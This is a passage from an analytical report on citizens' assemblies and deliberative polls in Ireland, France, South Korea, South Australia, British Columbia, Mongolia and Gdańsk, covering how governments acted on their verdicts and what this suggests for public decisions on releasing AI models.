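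In December 2013, eight months after the convention's vote, the government agreed to a referendum. On May 22, 2015, 62 percent of voters approved same-sex marriage, on a turnout of 61 percent. After the convention's vote, a spokesperson for the Catholic bishops had objected that "only the people of Ireland can amend the constitution," according to the Washington Blade. The spokesperson was right, and the need for a referendum ultimately helped the reformers, because the approval of 1.2 million voters is much harder to dispute than that of 79 convention members.

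It is uncertain how much the convention contributed. I-CONnect was already calling the recognition of same-sex marriage "seemingly inevitable" in 2013, and the Irish Examiner's *Campaigners hail 'milestone' for gay marriage equality* reported that conservative groups said they had expected the recommendation. The government was also much slower on other subjects. It answered four of the nine reports only in January 2016, almost two years after the convention finished, according to the official Citizens' Assembly website.

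### Abortion

Ireland's next assembly had no politician members. From 2016 to 2018, 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, considered five subjects that the Oireachtas had set. The first was the Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983. *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017) explains that the amendment gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. It ruled out abortion in nearly all cases.

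The members spent five weekends on the amendment and voted in stages in April 2017. In the first ballot, 87 percent voted against keeping it in full. In the second, 50 members voted to replace or amend it and 39 to delete it. In the third, a majority chose wording that would leave abortion law to the Oireachtas. Members then voted on each possible ground for abortion and how late in pregnancy it should apply. According to newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017), 93 percent would allow abortion when there was a substantial physical risk to the woman's life, and 90 percent when the risk was suicide. Amnesty International, which welcomed the result, noted that about two thirds would allow it on request, at least in early pregnancy.

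In a dispute over the second ballot, some members said they had chosen replacement over deletion because of legal advice from Laffoy, who refused to hold the vote again, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. If six of the 50 had switched sides, deletion would have won, so one answer from the chair may have decided the ballot. The Pro Life Campaign, which opposes abortion, made a broader complaint, calling the assembly a "farce" and accusing it of abandoning "even the pretence of balance," according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*.

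The assembly's report went to a committee of both houses of parliament, which preferred simply to delete the amendment. The government instead proposed replacing it with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law, which was close to what the assembly's members had asked for. It also published an outline of the law it meant to pass, so people knew roughly what would follow a yes vote. On May 25, 2018, 66 percent of voters voted yes.

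The law parliament passed that December allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. It is narrower than the assembly wanted. Hot Press' *Citizens' Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reported that most members also supported abortion for serious fetal abnormalities that are unlikely to be fatal. Politicians dropped this proposal before the referendum, which gave parliament the power to legislate and left the details to it.

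The Irish referendums also roughly test whether an assembly's vote matches what the public would decide after study and discussion. The first three proposals below came from the Convention on the Constitution and the last from the Citizens' Assembly.

| Proposal | Support among members | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% (2015) |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents | 50% | 27% (2015) |
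| Remove the offense of blasphemy from the constitution | 61% | 65% (2018) |
| Remove or change the Eighth Amendment | 87% | 66% (2018) |

On three of the four questions, most members and most voters agreed, though members were usually keener on change. The exception was the age of presidents, where the convention favored change by 50 to 47. If its vote had been binding, it would have imposed a change that almost three quarters of voters rejected on the same day that they approved same-sex marriage.

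The voters had not gone through the members' program of study, so this doesn't refute the idea. The gap may come from what members learned or from the kind of person who agrees to spend weekends in an assembly, and referendum results cannot separate these two explanations.

### Climate advice that went to parliament

The same assembly spent two weekends in autumn 2017 discussing how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. It made 13 recommendations, each backed by at least 80 percent of the members who voted. The recommendations included higher carbon taxes and a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming. None required a change to the constitution, so no referendum followed.

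Instead, parliament set up a special committee in 2018 to work through the recommendations. Its March 2019 report supported much of what the assembly's members wanted, and the government drew on it for a climate plan that June. A 2021 law set binding limits on emissions over five-year periods and a target of cutting them by 51 percent between 2018 and 2030. Elected politicians authorized all of this and chose what to leave out. The parties on the committee disagreed about the carbon tax, which the government later raised anyway. Farming is Ireland's largest source of greenhouse gases, and a large majority of the assembly had supported a tax on farm emissions, but the committee did not take it up because confronting farmers was too politically risky.

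Still, the committee was a group of politicians whose job was to answer the advice point by point, which many mini-publics lack. It could also build cross-party agreement that would outlast one government. An assembly that reports to a single minister depends much more on that minister staying in office and interested.

### The two referendums lost in 2024

A new assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the former European Commission official Catherine Day, considered gender equality from January 2020 to April 2021. The pandemic moved most of its work online. Three of its 45 recommendations concerned the constitution. The members wanted an explicit guarantee of gender equality, protection for families not founded on marriage, and a replacement for a 1937 clause about women's "life within the home." The new clause would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and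 the wider community.

In 2022 a parliamentary committee drafted wording that followed this advice closely. The government put different wording to the voters:

- It left out the guarantee of gender equality.
- It extended the constitutional idea of the family to "other durable relationships" besides marriage, which was near to what the members wanted but introduced a term that ministers struggled to define.
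- It had the state "strive to support" the care that family members give one another. "Strive" was weaker than a duty to take reasonable measures, and care outside the family had disappeared.

On March 8, 2024, 68 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 74 percent rejected the care amendment, the latter being the highest percentage of no votes in any Irish referendum. Turnout was only 44 percent.

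Voters never saw the assembly's proposal on care, although the defeat is often taken as the assembly's failure. Some carers and disability campaigners opposed the government's text because they thought it left relatives to do the work, an objection that would have had less force against the assembly's version. The change of wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the family amendment stayed much closer to the assembly's advice and still lost by two to one.

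### Macron's promise

French assemblies began with a bolder promise. Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax rise. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice." According to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), Macron promised that, "without filter," he would put their most fully developed proposals to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or apply them directly by regulation.

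Almost everyone forgot that Macron's promise to pass on the proposals unaltered was conditional. According to La Grande Conversation's *Deux conventions citoyennes* (2023), it applied only if the members had written the proposals in a form that could go straight to lawmakers or become regulations. On this reading, he had promised to deliver the text, not to make it law. The French constitution voids any instruction that binds a member of parliament's vote, so a president cannot give a citizens' convention the power to legislate.

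The members of France's citizens' climate convention met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. They approved their full report with 95 percent of the votes cast. In that report, Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2020), they confidently describe themselves as an image of French society "capable of representing you" and as having the power to decide and to change things.

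The assembly members stress that they did not put themselves forward, since organizers reached them through randomly generated phone numbers. But people who answered could decline, and the research paper *Citoyens délibératifs* concludes that the recruitment selected motivated volunteers with time to spare.

### Who shaped the climate proposals

Critics of the convention argued that its experts and organizers had steered the members toward ambitious policies. Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired its governing committee, had been a leading negotiator of the Paris climate agreement. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*, she told a parliamentary hearing in 2020 that she had wanted to get away from climate specialists and listen to citizens, because she assumed society was ready to go further than politicians believed. An organizer who holds that view may choose speakers and questions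 that confirm it, even without meaning to.

Experts also took part at every stage. A support group advised the members as they developed their ideas, then rated each objective's likely effect on emissions from one star to three. A committee of lawyers turned many of the proposals into draft legislation. The members needed this help because Macron had promised to pass on proposals unaltered only if they were ready for lawmakers, and few people chosen by lottery can draft legislation. Terra Nova, a think tank whose director was the other chair, acknowledged the danger that experts might dominate the citizens.

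The results give mixed evidence of steering. Agreement was very high, with 98 percent supporting, for example, a compulsory label showing the carbon footprint of products. This could mean that the members had heard little serious opposition or simply that they liked the idea. But they did not propose reviving the carbon tax increase, which many climate economists recommend and which experts would probably have obtained if they had controlled the outcome. The members also voted down a proposal to shorten the working week to 28 hours.

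The members also judged the government more harshly than their advisers did in at least one case. Before the members met again in February 2021 to assess the climate bill, two of the support group's experts gave them notes on how the bill treated each proposal. In the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), the experts wrote that replacing the carbon label with a broader environmental one would help make the transition ethical by not neglecting other environmental problems. The members still gave the government's overall response very low marks.

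The mandate may have been the strongest influence. It limited members to deciding how to reach a target, not whether the target was worthwhile. Members who thought 40 percent was too much or too little could not vote on it. Governments can reasonably set a goal and ask citizens how to meet it, but the result is then poor evidence that the public would accept the goal.

### What happened to the 149 proposals

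Macron received the climate convention's members in June 2020 and said he was ready to open a discussion "without filter" on 146 of the proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale question *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. He rejected a lower speed limit on motorways, a levy on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. In December he told an interviewer that something was not the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it.

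The government put its climate bill to the National Assembly in February 2021, and the law took effect that August. Many proposals survived only in a weaker form:

- The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train takes less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours.
- They wanted compulsory energy renovation of all buildings by 2040. The law instead phases out the letting of the worst-insulated homes.
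- They wanted a referendum on making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. Parliament created a lesser offense without a referendum.

Another proposal, to cut the value-added tax on train tickets from 10 to 5.5 percent, failed in the debates on the 2021 budget. Deputies rejected it, and although the Senate approved it at first reading, the government opposed it, according to the campaign network Réseau Action Climat. The number of proposals "adopted" depends on whether altered versions count, which helps explain how ministers could call the law a success while members felt betrayed. In September 2020, a member named Pierre Ruscassie was already describing the process as "without filter, but with amendments" in the title of a piece in *La CCC* (Ruscassie 2020).

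At their final meeting, the members rated the government's use of their proposals at 3.3 out of 10, according to Natura Sciences. They were more critical of the government's response than of the method, giving 6 out of 10 to the convention's usefulness in fighting climate change and 7.7 to the idea that such conventions could improve French democracy.

Their best mark for the follow-up, 6.1, went to a planned referendum on adding climate to Article 1 of the constitution. In the convention, 85 percent had voted for a text under which the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and the fight against climate change, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*. Macron agreed to put a similar text to voters, but both houses of the French parliament had to pass the same wording first. The Senate, where the right had a majority, thought "guarantees"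 would place the environment above other constitutional aims and insisted on a weaker verb. The government gave up in July 2021, so the Senate had in effect vetoed a referendum that both the president and the convention wanted.

### The end-of-life convention and its law

Macron was more cautious the next time. According to GenerationLibre's *Réformer la fin de vie* (2026), he said during the 2022 election campaign that he would refer end-of-life rules to a citizens' convention and then, based on its conclusions, let parliament or the people decide. The convention's 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 at the CESE, the constitutional body that advises the French government on economic and social matters. The prime minister asked them whether the existing rules suited the situations dying patients faced or needed changes.

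The question put to France's citizens' convention on the end of life left room for members who wanted no change, and the convention's report sets out the minority's case at length. According to CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), 75.6 percent of those voting supported some form of assisted dying and 23.2 percent opposed it. Opponents wanted the state to apply the existing law on palliative care properly first, and feared for dependent and disabled people. Members also disagreed about what form assisted dying should take. The most popular option, with 39.9 percent, would let patients choose between assisted suicide, in which they take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it. Another 28.2 percent wanted assisted suicide as the rule and euthanasia as an exception.

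Deliberation seems to have affected many members. In a survey by the research center Crédoc, answered by 123 members, more than half said they had changed their minds on the question during the convention. Members may misremember their first opinions, and a third did not respond, but the result is still a good sign that the votes reflected more than the opinions members arrived with.

On April 3, 2023, the day after the members adopted their report, Macron promised a bill by the end of the summer. It arrived in April 2024, but he dissolved the National Assembly two months later, before deputies had finished considering it. A member of parliament later reintroduced the measure, and the deputies approved it by 305 votes to 199 in May 2025, according to Burnod (2026). The Senate rejected it three times, and a joint committee failed to find a compromise. The French constitution lets the National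 Assembly make the final decision in such cases, and on July 15, 2026, it passed the bill by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026).

The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August with three reservations, one of which protects pharmacists unwilling to take part. Macron said the ruling completed "an exemplary democratic debate," according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), and he signed the law on August 18. Patients still cannot use it because it needs decrees on the procedure and on a supervisory commission. The health minister has promised these for January 2027, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Aide à mourir* (2026). The decree on the procedure was still a draft on December 2, 2026, according to Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille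 la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026).

The law follows the convention on the main question, and health workers can refuse to take part, as 78 percent of the members wanted. However, parliament chose the members' second most popular option for the form of assisted dying. Patients must take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026). Parliament also limited access to adults, a point on which the members had reached no conclusion.

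The law's authority comes from the deputies who passed it. After the vote, CESE president Claire Thoury said that citizens' conventions replace neither parliament nor political decisions, according to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026). The convention gave supporters of the law an argument, and the government cited the convention's vote among its reasons for the 2024 bill. But the convention's majority was three to one, while the deputies who voted for or against the law split 55 to 45, and the law had no majority in the Senate.

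### Voters and parliaments as the final judges

Irish voters made the final decision because the Irish constitution requires a referendum for every amendment, not because a government chose to honor an assembly. On climate, politicians decided in both Ireland and France. The main contrast is therefore between a public vote on one specific change and a parliamentary vote on a law with many parts. A referendum gives a decision stronger support. An Irish opponent of abortion could dismiss the assembly as a farce but had to accept that two thirds of voters had approved the change. French opponents of assisted dying can point out that one house of parliament rejected the law every time.

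But a referendum suits a short question. French voters could not sensibly have voted on 149 proposals about packaging, insulation and farm subsidies, and someone in government would have had to choose which ones to put to them. Referendums can also fail, and they are slow. Ireland held its marriage referendum 25 months after the convention's vote, and its abortion referendum 13 months after the assembly's vote. Parliaments are not reliably faster. France needed 14 months for its climate law and 40 for its law on assisted dying.

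Governments have kept modest promises to assemblies better than ambitious ones. Irish governments promised to respond to recommendations and did, though often late. Macron seemed to promise that he would adopt the climate convention's proposals, and its members judged him by that standard. For the later end-of-life convention, he promised only that others would decide, and its main recommendation became law. A more careful promise might not have saved the climate proposals, however, because they would have imposed costs on drivers, airlines, landlords and farmers, while assisted dying was a single reform. France's third convention, on how to organize children's time, had 130 members and met from June to November 2025. Its conclusions were meant only to inform the government, according to CESE's *Dossier de presse* (2025).

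In both countries, politicians controlled what happened between the members' vote and the final decision. They could delay, shorten a list, replace "reasonable measures" with "strive", or let a referendum fail in the Senate. In 2024, Irish voters could reject the government's text but could not choose the assembly's instead. A convener who wanted to prevent this could let the members reconvene to approve the final wording, or require the government to put the assembly's version on the ballot beside its own.

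## When random bodies were asked to approve or stop something

The Irish and French assemblies mostly advised on changes to the law, and politicians could rewrite that advice before anyone acted on it. A few randomly selected bodies have instead ruled on a single project, such as whether to finish two nuclear reactors or bury other countries' nuclear waste. Politicians have less room to rewrite a yes-or-no verdict, and it is easier to see whether a government has followed it.

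### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and cancel two reactors under construction, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The nuclear regulator had approved them a year earlier, and builders had completed almost 29 percent of the work. Kim and Bae (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, put the money already spent at 1.8 trillion won (about $1.6 billion), out of a planned 8.6 trillion. Canceling would have cost another trillion won in compensation.

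*Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) reports that in June Moon said he would let a deliberative poll settle the matter and would accept the result unconditionally. The cabinet decided on June 27 to suspend construction. The board of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-controlled operator, agreed on July 14, a day later than planned because its union had protested. The company expected the three-month stop to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That is a little over 1 percent of the price of the reactors.

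A committee of nine ran the process. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each saw a list of candidates for the committee and named those they wanted to exclude. In August and September the committee surveyed 20,006 people. About a quarter of them, 5,047, were willing to take part, and a draw stratified by demographic traits picked 500. That rate is far above the 2.9 percent who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK, but it doesn't count people who refused to answer the survey. As Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* explained, organizers could check for self-selection by comparing the 500 with the 20,000 on their attitudes to the issue as well as on age or gender.

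An orientation day on September 16 drew 478 of the 500. They then took lessons online, and on September 28 the committee mailed them a 70-page sourcebook. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such processes, the committee wrote two of its four chapters and the rival camps wrote the other two. The discussions from October 13 to 15 had 471 participants, who also answered the last two of four surveys.

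On October 20, the committee announced that 59.5 percent of the citizens wanted construction to resume and 40.5 percent wanted it to stop for good, a split of about 280 people to 191. On a separate question, 53.2 percent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. Two days later, Moon accepted the verdict and asked the voters who had supported his pledge to accept it too. He thanked the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people," according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The verdict was legally only advice, but it took effect because Moon had publicly promised to obey it and his government had the power to do so.

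### How the undecided made up their minds

About 130 participants were undecided when the three-day final meeting began and only about 13 when it ended, according to *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019). The initially undecided group was larger than the final margin of 89 votes, and most of its members chose to resume construction.

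Their reasons were probably practical. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, found that participants cared most about safety and generally wanted less nuclear power. She inferred that they voted to finish the reactors because the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. Kim and colleagues, who work at a graduate school linked to the operator's parent company, found that people who gave more weight to a stable and cheap supply of electricity tended to favor construction, while those who gave more weight to safety and the environment tended to oppose it. Household electricity bills made little difference.

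There is less evidence that participants crossed from one side to the other. *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea* (*Energy Policy*, 2020) found that they did not completely change their original opinions but became more sympathetic to the other side's. The committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, 2017), but some of them may have moved from "undecided" to "resume."

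An AI assembly would probably begin with even more undecided members, since few people have a view on whether a particular model is safe to release. Whoever writes the briefing book and decides who speaks last would then have a lot of influence.

### Complaints from both sides

The Korean camps fought over this kind of influence. On September 24 the delegation for resuming construction (2017) protested that the committee had asked ministries to stop state-funded institutes and the operator from campaigning for the reactors, while the government went on promoting its nuclear phase-out. Four days later the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained about the sourcebook. Its side had raised 19 objections to the opponents' material. The opponents had accepted two and printed five as notes, leaving 12 claims that the society considered false. Kim and Bae give a more favorable account. They report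 that the committee let researchers from state institutes take part in the debates and that the government closed its energy-transition website during the process.

In interviews with Huang and colleagues, campaigners against the reactors raised other grievances. They had less money and fewer friendly experts than the nuclear industry. They wanted extra weight for young people and residents near the plants, but did not get it. The government had also chosen the question without consulting them, and had limited it to these two reactors rather than asking whether South Korea should use nuclear power at all. One campaigner said the government had allowed three months to avoid delaying the energy ministry's next electricity plan. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) also criticized the short deliberation and the neglect of local residents.

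The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argued that the exercise should not have been held at all, because Moon had won the election after pledging to stop construction and should simply have stopped it. The objection has some force, because millions of people had voted for a candidate with that pledge and 280 people then undid it. But voters choose a president for many reasons, so a vote for Moon was not necessarily a vote against the two reactors.

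The panel ruled against the president who had set it up, which is better evidence that the process was fair than complaints from both sides. But Moon may not have minded much. Huang and colleagues argue that neither answer would have hurt him, and mention the criticism that he used the panel to escape blame for dropping an expensive pledge. Kim and Bae quote a source in the ruling camp who told a newspaper at the end of May, before the process existed, that construction was too far along to stop and that the pledge would have to change. The second survey answer also gave Moon support for his wider phase-out, which he continued.

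South Korean governments have since chosen case by case how to consult the public. In 2020, 81.4 percent of a panel of local citizens approved more storage for spent fuel at the Wolseong plant (The Asia Business Daily, *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*). When the government was considering new reactors in January 2026, it used an ordinary opinion poll, in which 70 percent of respondents wanted construction to go ahead (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*). A president with this discretion can avoid convening a panel that might give an inconvenient answer.

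### The hospital on Jeju

A year after Shin-Gori, the governor of Jeju, a self-governing South Korean island province, received a much less convenient verdict from a public deliberation. A Chinese-backed company had built the country's first for-profit hospital there. The national health ministry had approved it, and it needed only the governor's permission to open. Opponents feared it would undermine public health insurance. In February 2018, 1,068 residents used a local ordinance to demand the deliberation, and the governor agreed.

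The method was much the same as for the reactors. The organizers surveyed 3,012 islanders and recruited a panel, and 180 panelists stayed to the end. On October 4 the organizers announced that 58.9 percent opposed opening the hospital and 38.9 percent supported it. The governor said he would respect the result as far as possible. On December 5 he gave the hospital permission to open, on the condition that it treat only foreigners.

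Kim and Bae compare the two cases to explain why one government obeyed and the other did not. They give three reasons:

- The quality of deliberation was lower on Jeju. The hospital boycotted the sessions, and a local television debate had four speakers who all opposed it.
- The panel's answer contradicted the provincial government's policy completely. The Shin-Gori panel had rejected one of Moon's aims but supported the other.
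- Obeying would have been expensive. The company had spent 77.8 billion won on the hospital and threatened to sue for about 100 billion, whereas finishing the reactors avoided writing off money already spent.

The first reason is the weakest justification for overruling a panel, because if a boycott counts against the verdict, any company that expects to lose has an incentive to stay away. The other two seem closer to what moved the governor, and they give reason to doubt that a government would obey an assembly's "no" to a finished AI model. However, two cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of policy.

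In the end the hospital did not open, so the panel's majority got what it wanted even though the governor had not obeyed it. The company sued for the right to treat Koreans, and in April 2019 the province revoked its permit because the hospital had not opened in time.

*Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compared two Korean deliberations on nuclear policy and concluded that deliberation works better when participants can expect the government to accept their conclusion. A promise to follow the verdict may therefore improve the verdict itself, as well as make it more likely to take effect.

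### South Australia's nuclear waste

In 2016 the state government of South Australia was considering importing 138,000 tonnes of high-level nuclear waste from around the world and charging to store it. No other government had tried such a business on that scale. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended pursuing the idea. The premier, Jay Weatherill, then consulted the public in stages. According to World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, a jury of 50 chose the issues for the state to discuss, officials held more than 200 public sessions, and a second jury of about 350 considered whether to go ahead.

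The second jury had to say under what circumstances, "if any," the state could pursue the plan. It met for six days over three weekends in October and November and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. The jurors could have listed conditions, but two thirds of them rejected the plan "under any circumstances." In its 50-page report, the jury questioned the plan's economics and safety and the trustworthiness of those behind it, and cited the lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people.

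If the public had been evenly split, a fair draw of 350 people would almost never have produced a two-thirds majority against the plan. Self-selection is a more serious concern than chance. World Nuclear News, an industry publication, complained that the "randomly" selected jury favored people who had opted in. The jurors may therefore have held stronger views on nuclear waste than the general public, though the complaint does not establish which side those views favored.

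Weatherill did not treat the verdict as final. He said that the government had to consider all community views, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). He then proposed a referendum. Mark Parnell, a Green member of the state's upper house, said that the idea "defies belief" and that the government lacked the votes to hold a referendum, according to *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead?* on the activist site Indymedia linksunten. The opposition Liberal Party had also come out against the nuclear waste plan. In 2017 Weatherill called the plan "dead," Indymedia linksunten reported.

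Weatherill had a reasonable case for a referendum. The jury's role was to advise, and anyone who thinks 350 people cannot bind a whole state should welcome a statewide vote. But he proposed the referendum only after the jury had said no, which made it look as if he would keep asking until he got a yes. He could have avoided the quarrel by announcing at the start that a "no" would end the matter and a "yes" would go to a referendum.

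It is also hard to say how much the jury contributed to stopping the plan. The head of the lobby group Business SA said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." The Liberals, unlike the jury, could block the plan in parliament, but the jury's two-thirds verdict surely made it easier for them to turn against it.

### Referendums, compulsory polls and binding promises

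Moon and Weatherill were free to choose how they would treat a verdict. Other governments have tied their hands beforehand, at least in part.

The Canadian province of British Columbia put a randomly selected assembly's proposal to a referendum. In 2004 it asked 160 randomly selected citizens whether to change how it elected its legislature. Over almost ten months, they held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In December they recommended BC-STV, a system in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several members. According to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, the government had promised to introduce legislation in time for the 2009 election if voters approved. The ballot asked whether to adopt BC-STV "as recommended by" the assembly, so politicians could not substitute their own version the way the Irish government did with the 2024 care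 amendment.

But the government also kept control by requiring the proposal to win 60 percent of the vote and a majority in at least 60 percent of the districts. On May 17, 2005, it won 57 percent of the vote, according to FairVote's *BC-STV*, so the old system stayed. The Shin-Gori verdict, at 59.5 percent, would also have missed a 60 percent threshold. Construction might still have resumed, depending on which option needed the 60 percent.

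Since February 2017, Mongolia's parliament has been legally required to hold a deliberative poll before it can consider amendments to certain provisions of the constitution, including those on parliament, the president and the prime minister. According to Stanford News (2017), the idea came from a successful poll in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, where the mayor ordered the city's borrowing to follow participants' ranking of 14 projects. In the first national poll, in April 2017, 669 people from a random sample of 1,515 spent two days discussing six themes.

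Mongolia's parliament must hold a deliberative poll on constitutional amendments, but it doesn't have to follow the results. Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, adds that the ruling party controlled the questions. It held 65 of the 76 seats, enough to amend the constitution alone, and it chose the themes and appointed every member of the council that ran the poll. Participants received their briefing booklet only on the day of the final survey. In one question, the council asked whether the current system kept senior officials accountable, then asked for views on creating a new constitutional body to do so. Mongolians were worried about corruption, so few were likely to object, and the politicians drafting the amendments used the favorable answers to justify a powerful new control agency.

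Even with loaded questions, the participants rejected two of the proposals, a second chamber of parliament and an end to direct presidential elections. A second poll, in February 2023, had a clearer effect. Nearly 800 people took part. Among those with an opinion, 82 percent wanted a larger parliament and 71 percent wanted to elect part of it by proportional representation. Parliament then expanded from 76 to 126 seats, 48 of them proportional, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*. Fishkin directs the lab, so it has an interest in the method's success, and legislators may already have wanted the 50 extra seats.

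Under a similar law for AI, a company could still release a model whatever the randomly chosen citizens concluded, but it could not keep the release secret until it was too late to object.

The Polish city of Gdańsk came closest to a binding vote. It held assemblies in 2016 and 2017 on flooding, air pollution and civic engagement, and its mayor, Paweł Adamowicz, said he would treat recommendations with 80 percent support as binding. Neither the Shin-Gori nor the South Australian majority would have met that threshold. Such a high threshold keeps a city from acting on a narrow or accidental majority, but it also limits the promise to proposals that few people oppose.

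Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*, checked what became of the recommendations. The city carried out about 75 percent of them. Almost a quarter were too vague to assess, so the city clearly ignored very few. But at least 11 percent came about for outside reasons, such as national law, and the city had planned or even started some measures before the assemblies met. Officials and campaigners told her that the city had used the assemblies to win approval for what it already wanted to do, and nobody on either side had monitored whether it kept its promise.

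### Which of these conditions an AI decision meets

The South Korean and South Australian governments each asked about one clearly defined project. A question about releasing a named model can be almost as narrow. But an independent regulator had already licensed the Korean reactors, so the panel did not have to work out for itself whether the design was safe enough to build. American companies test their own models, and an assembly would have to rely on those tests or commission others. A pause is much harder to define. Someone would have to decide which training runs it covered, how long it lasted and what evidence would end it, and each choice could change the vote.

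Both governments could also enforce the answer they received. The South Korean state controlled the company building the reactors, and South Australia only had to drop its own plan. Frontier AI developers in the United States are private companies, and the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. Congress could make an assembly's verdict on a single American model binding by law, but enforcing a verdict on the whole field would need agreement between governments, because the law would not stop a developer in China.

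Waiting did little harm in either case. Nobody else was going to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6 while the citizens deliberated, and in South Australia construction had not begun. An AI company can also hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its competitors keep working, and a few months matter much more in AI than in the life of a power station.

The Korean cases suggest that a government's willingness to follow a panel also depends on how much money doing so would waste. Moon followed a panel that recommended finishing a project his country had already paid for, while Jeju's governor overruled one that recommended abandoning a finished hospital. By the time a frontier model is ready for release, its developer has already paid to train it, so a government whose panel rejected the release would be in the governor's position. South Australia asked its jury before spending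 anything on construction. The equivalent for AI would be to ask before a large training run begins, when a refusal would waste the least money, but the members would then have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

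## Surveys and experiments on whether outsiders accept the result

In South Korea, 471 people settled the future of two reactors for a country of about 51 million. If most other South Koreans had rejected the verdict, President Moon would have found it hard to keep his promise to follow it. An assembly that most people reject is unlikely to keep its power for long, even if it has a right to decide. There have been too few national assemblies, and they differ in too many ways, to show what makes people accept them, so researchers ask people to judge hypothetical decisions instead.

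### How the experiments work

In a *vignette experiment*, each respondent reads a short story about a political decision, then rates how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the result. A computer randomly assigns some people a version in which parliament decided alone and others a version in which a citizens' assembly advised it first. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a difference between their average ratings shows the effect of the assembly.

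A *conjoint experiment* tests many features at once. Respondents choose between two invented assemblies shown side by side, then repeat this with several new pairs. A computer randomly sets each assembly's features, such as the number of members or whether their decision is binding. Researchers then compare how often people chose assemblies with and without a feature, averaging over the other features. If people chose advisory assemblies 52 percent of the time and binding ones 48 percent, the effect of binding power would be minus 4 percentage points.

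That number is not the share of people who oppose binding assemblies, because a small group that always rejects them could produce the same result as a mild dislike that nearly everyone shares.

### Acceptance among the losers

People tend to accept a decision they wanted, however it was made. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) therefore tested how people respond to decisions they opposed. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week, then had each of them read that the country had decided against their preference. Parliament made the final decision in half of the versions they read, and voters made it in a referendum in the other half. In two thirds of the versions, a citizens' assembly had given advice first.

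Respondents who opposed the final decision had lost first in the assembly and then in parliament or at the polls if the decision followed the assembly's advice. If it went against the advice, the assembly had agreed with them. The averages below, on scales from 0 to 10, are calculated from estimates by Germann and colleagues.

| What the losing respondents read | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
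|---|---|---|
| Parliament decided without an assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament rejected an assembly's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament followed an assembly's advice | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Voters decided without an assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Voters rejected an assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Voters followed an assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.1 |

An assembly makes losers more willing to accept a decision than parliament alone does, provided parliament follows the assembly's advice. A referendum increases acceptance more, even without an assembly. Across both halves of the experiment, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised acceptance by 0.6 points, while a referendum raised it by 1.2. Germann and colleagues suggest that people may find it fairer to give everyone a voice than to give one to a randomly selected few.

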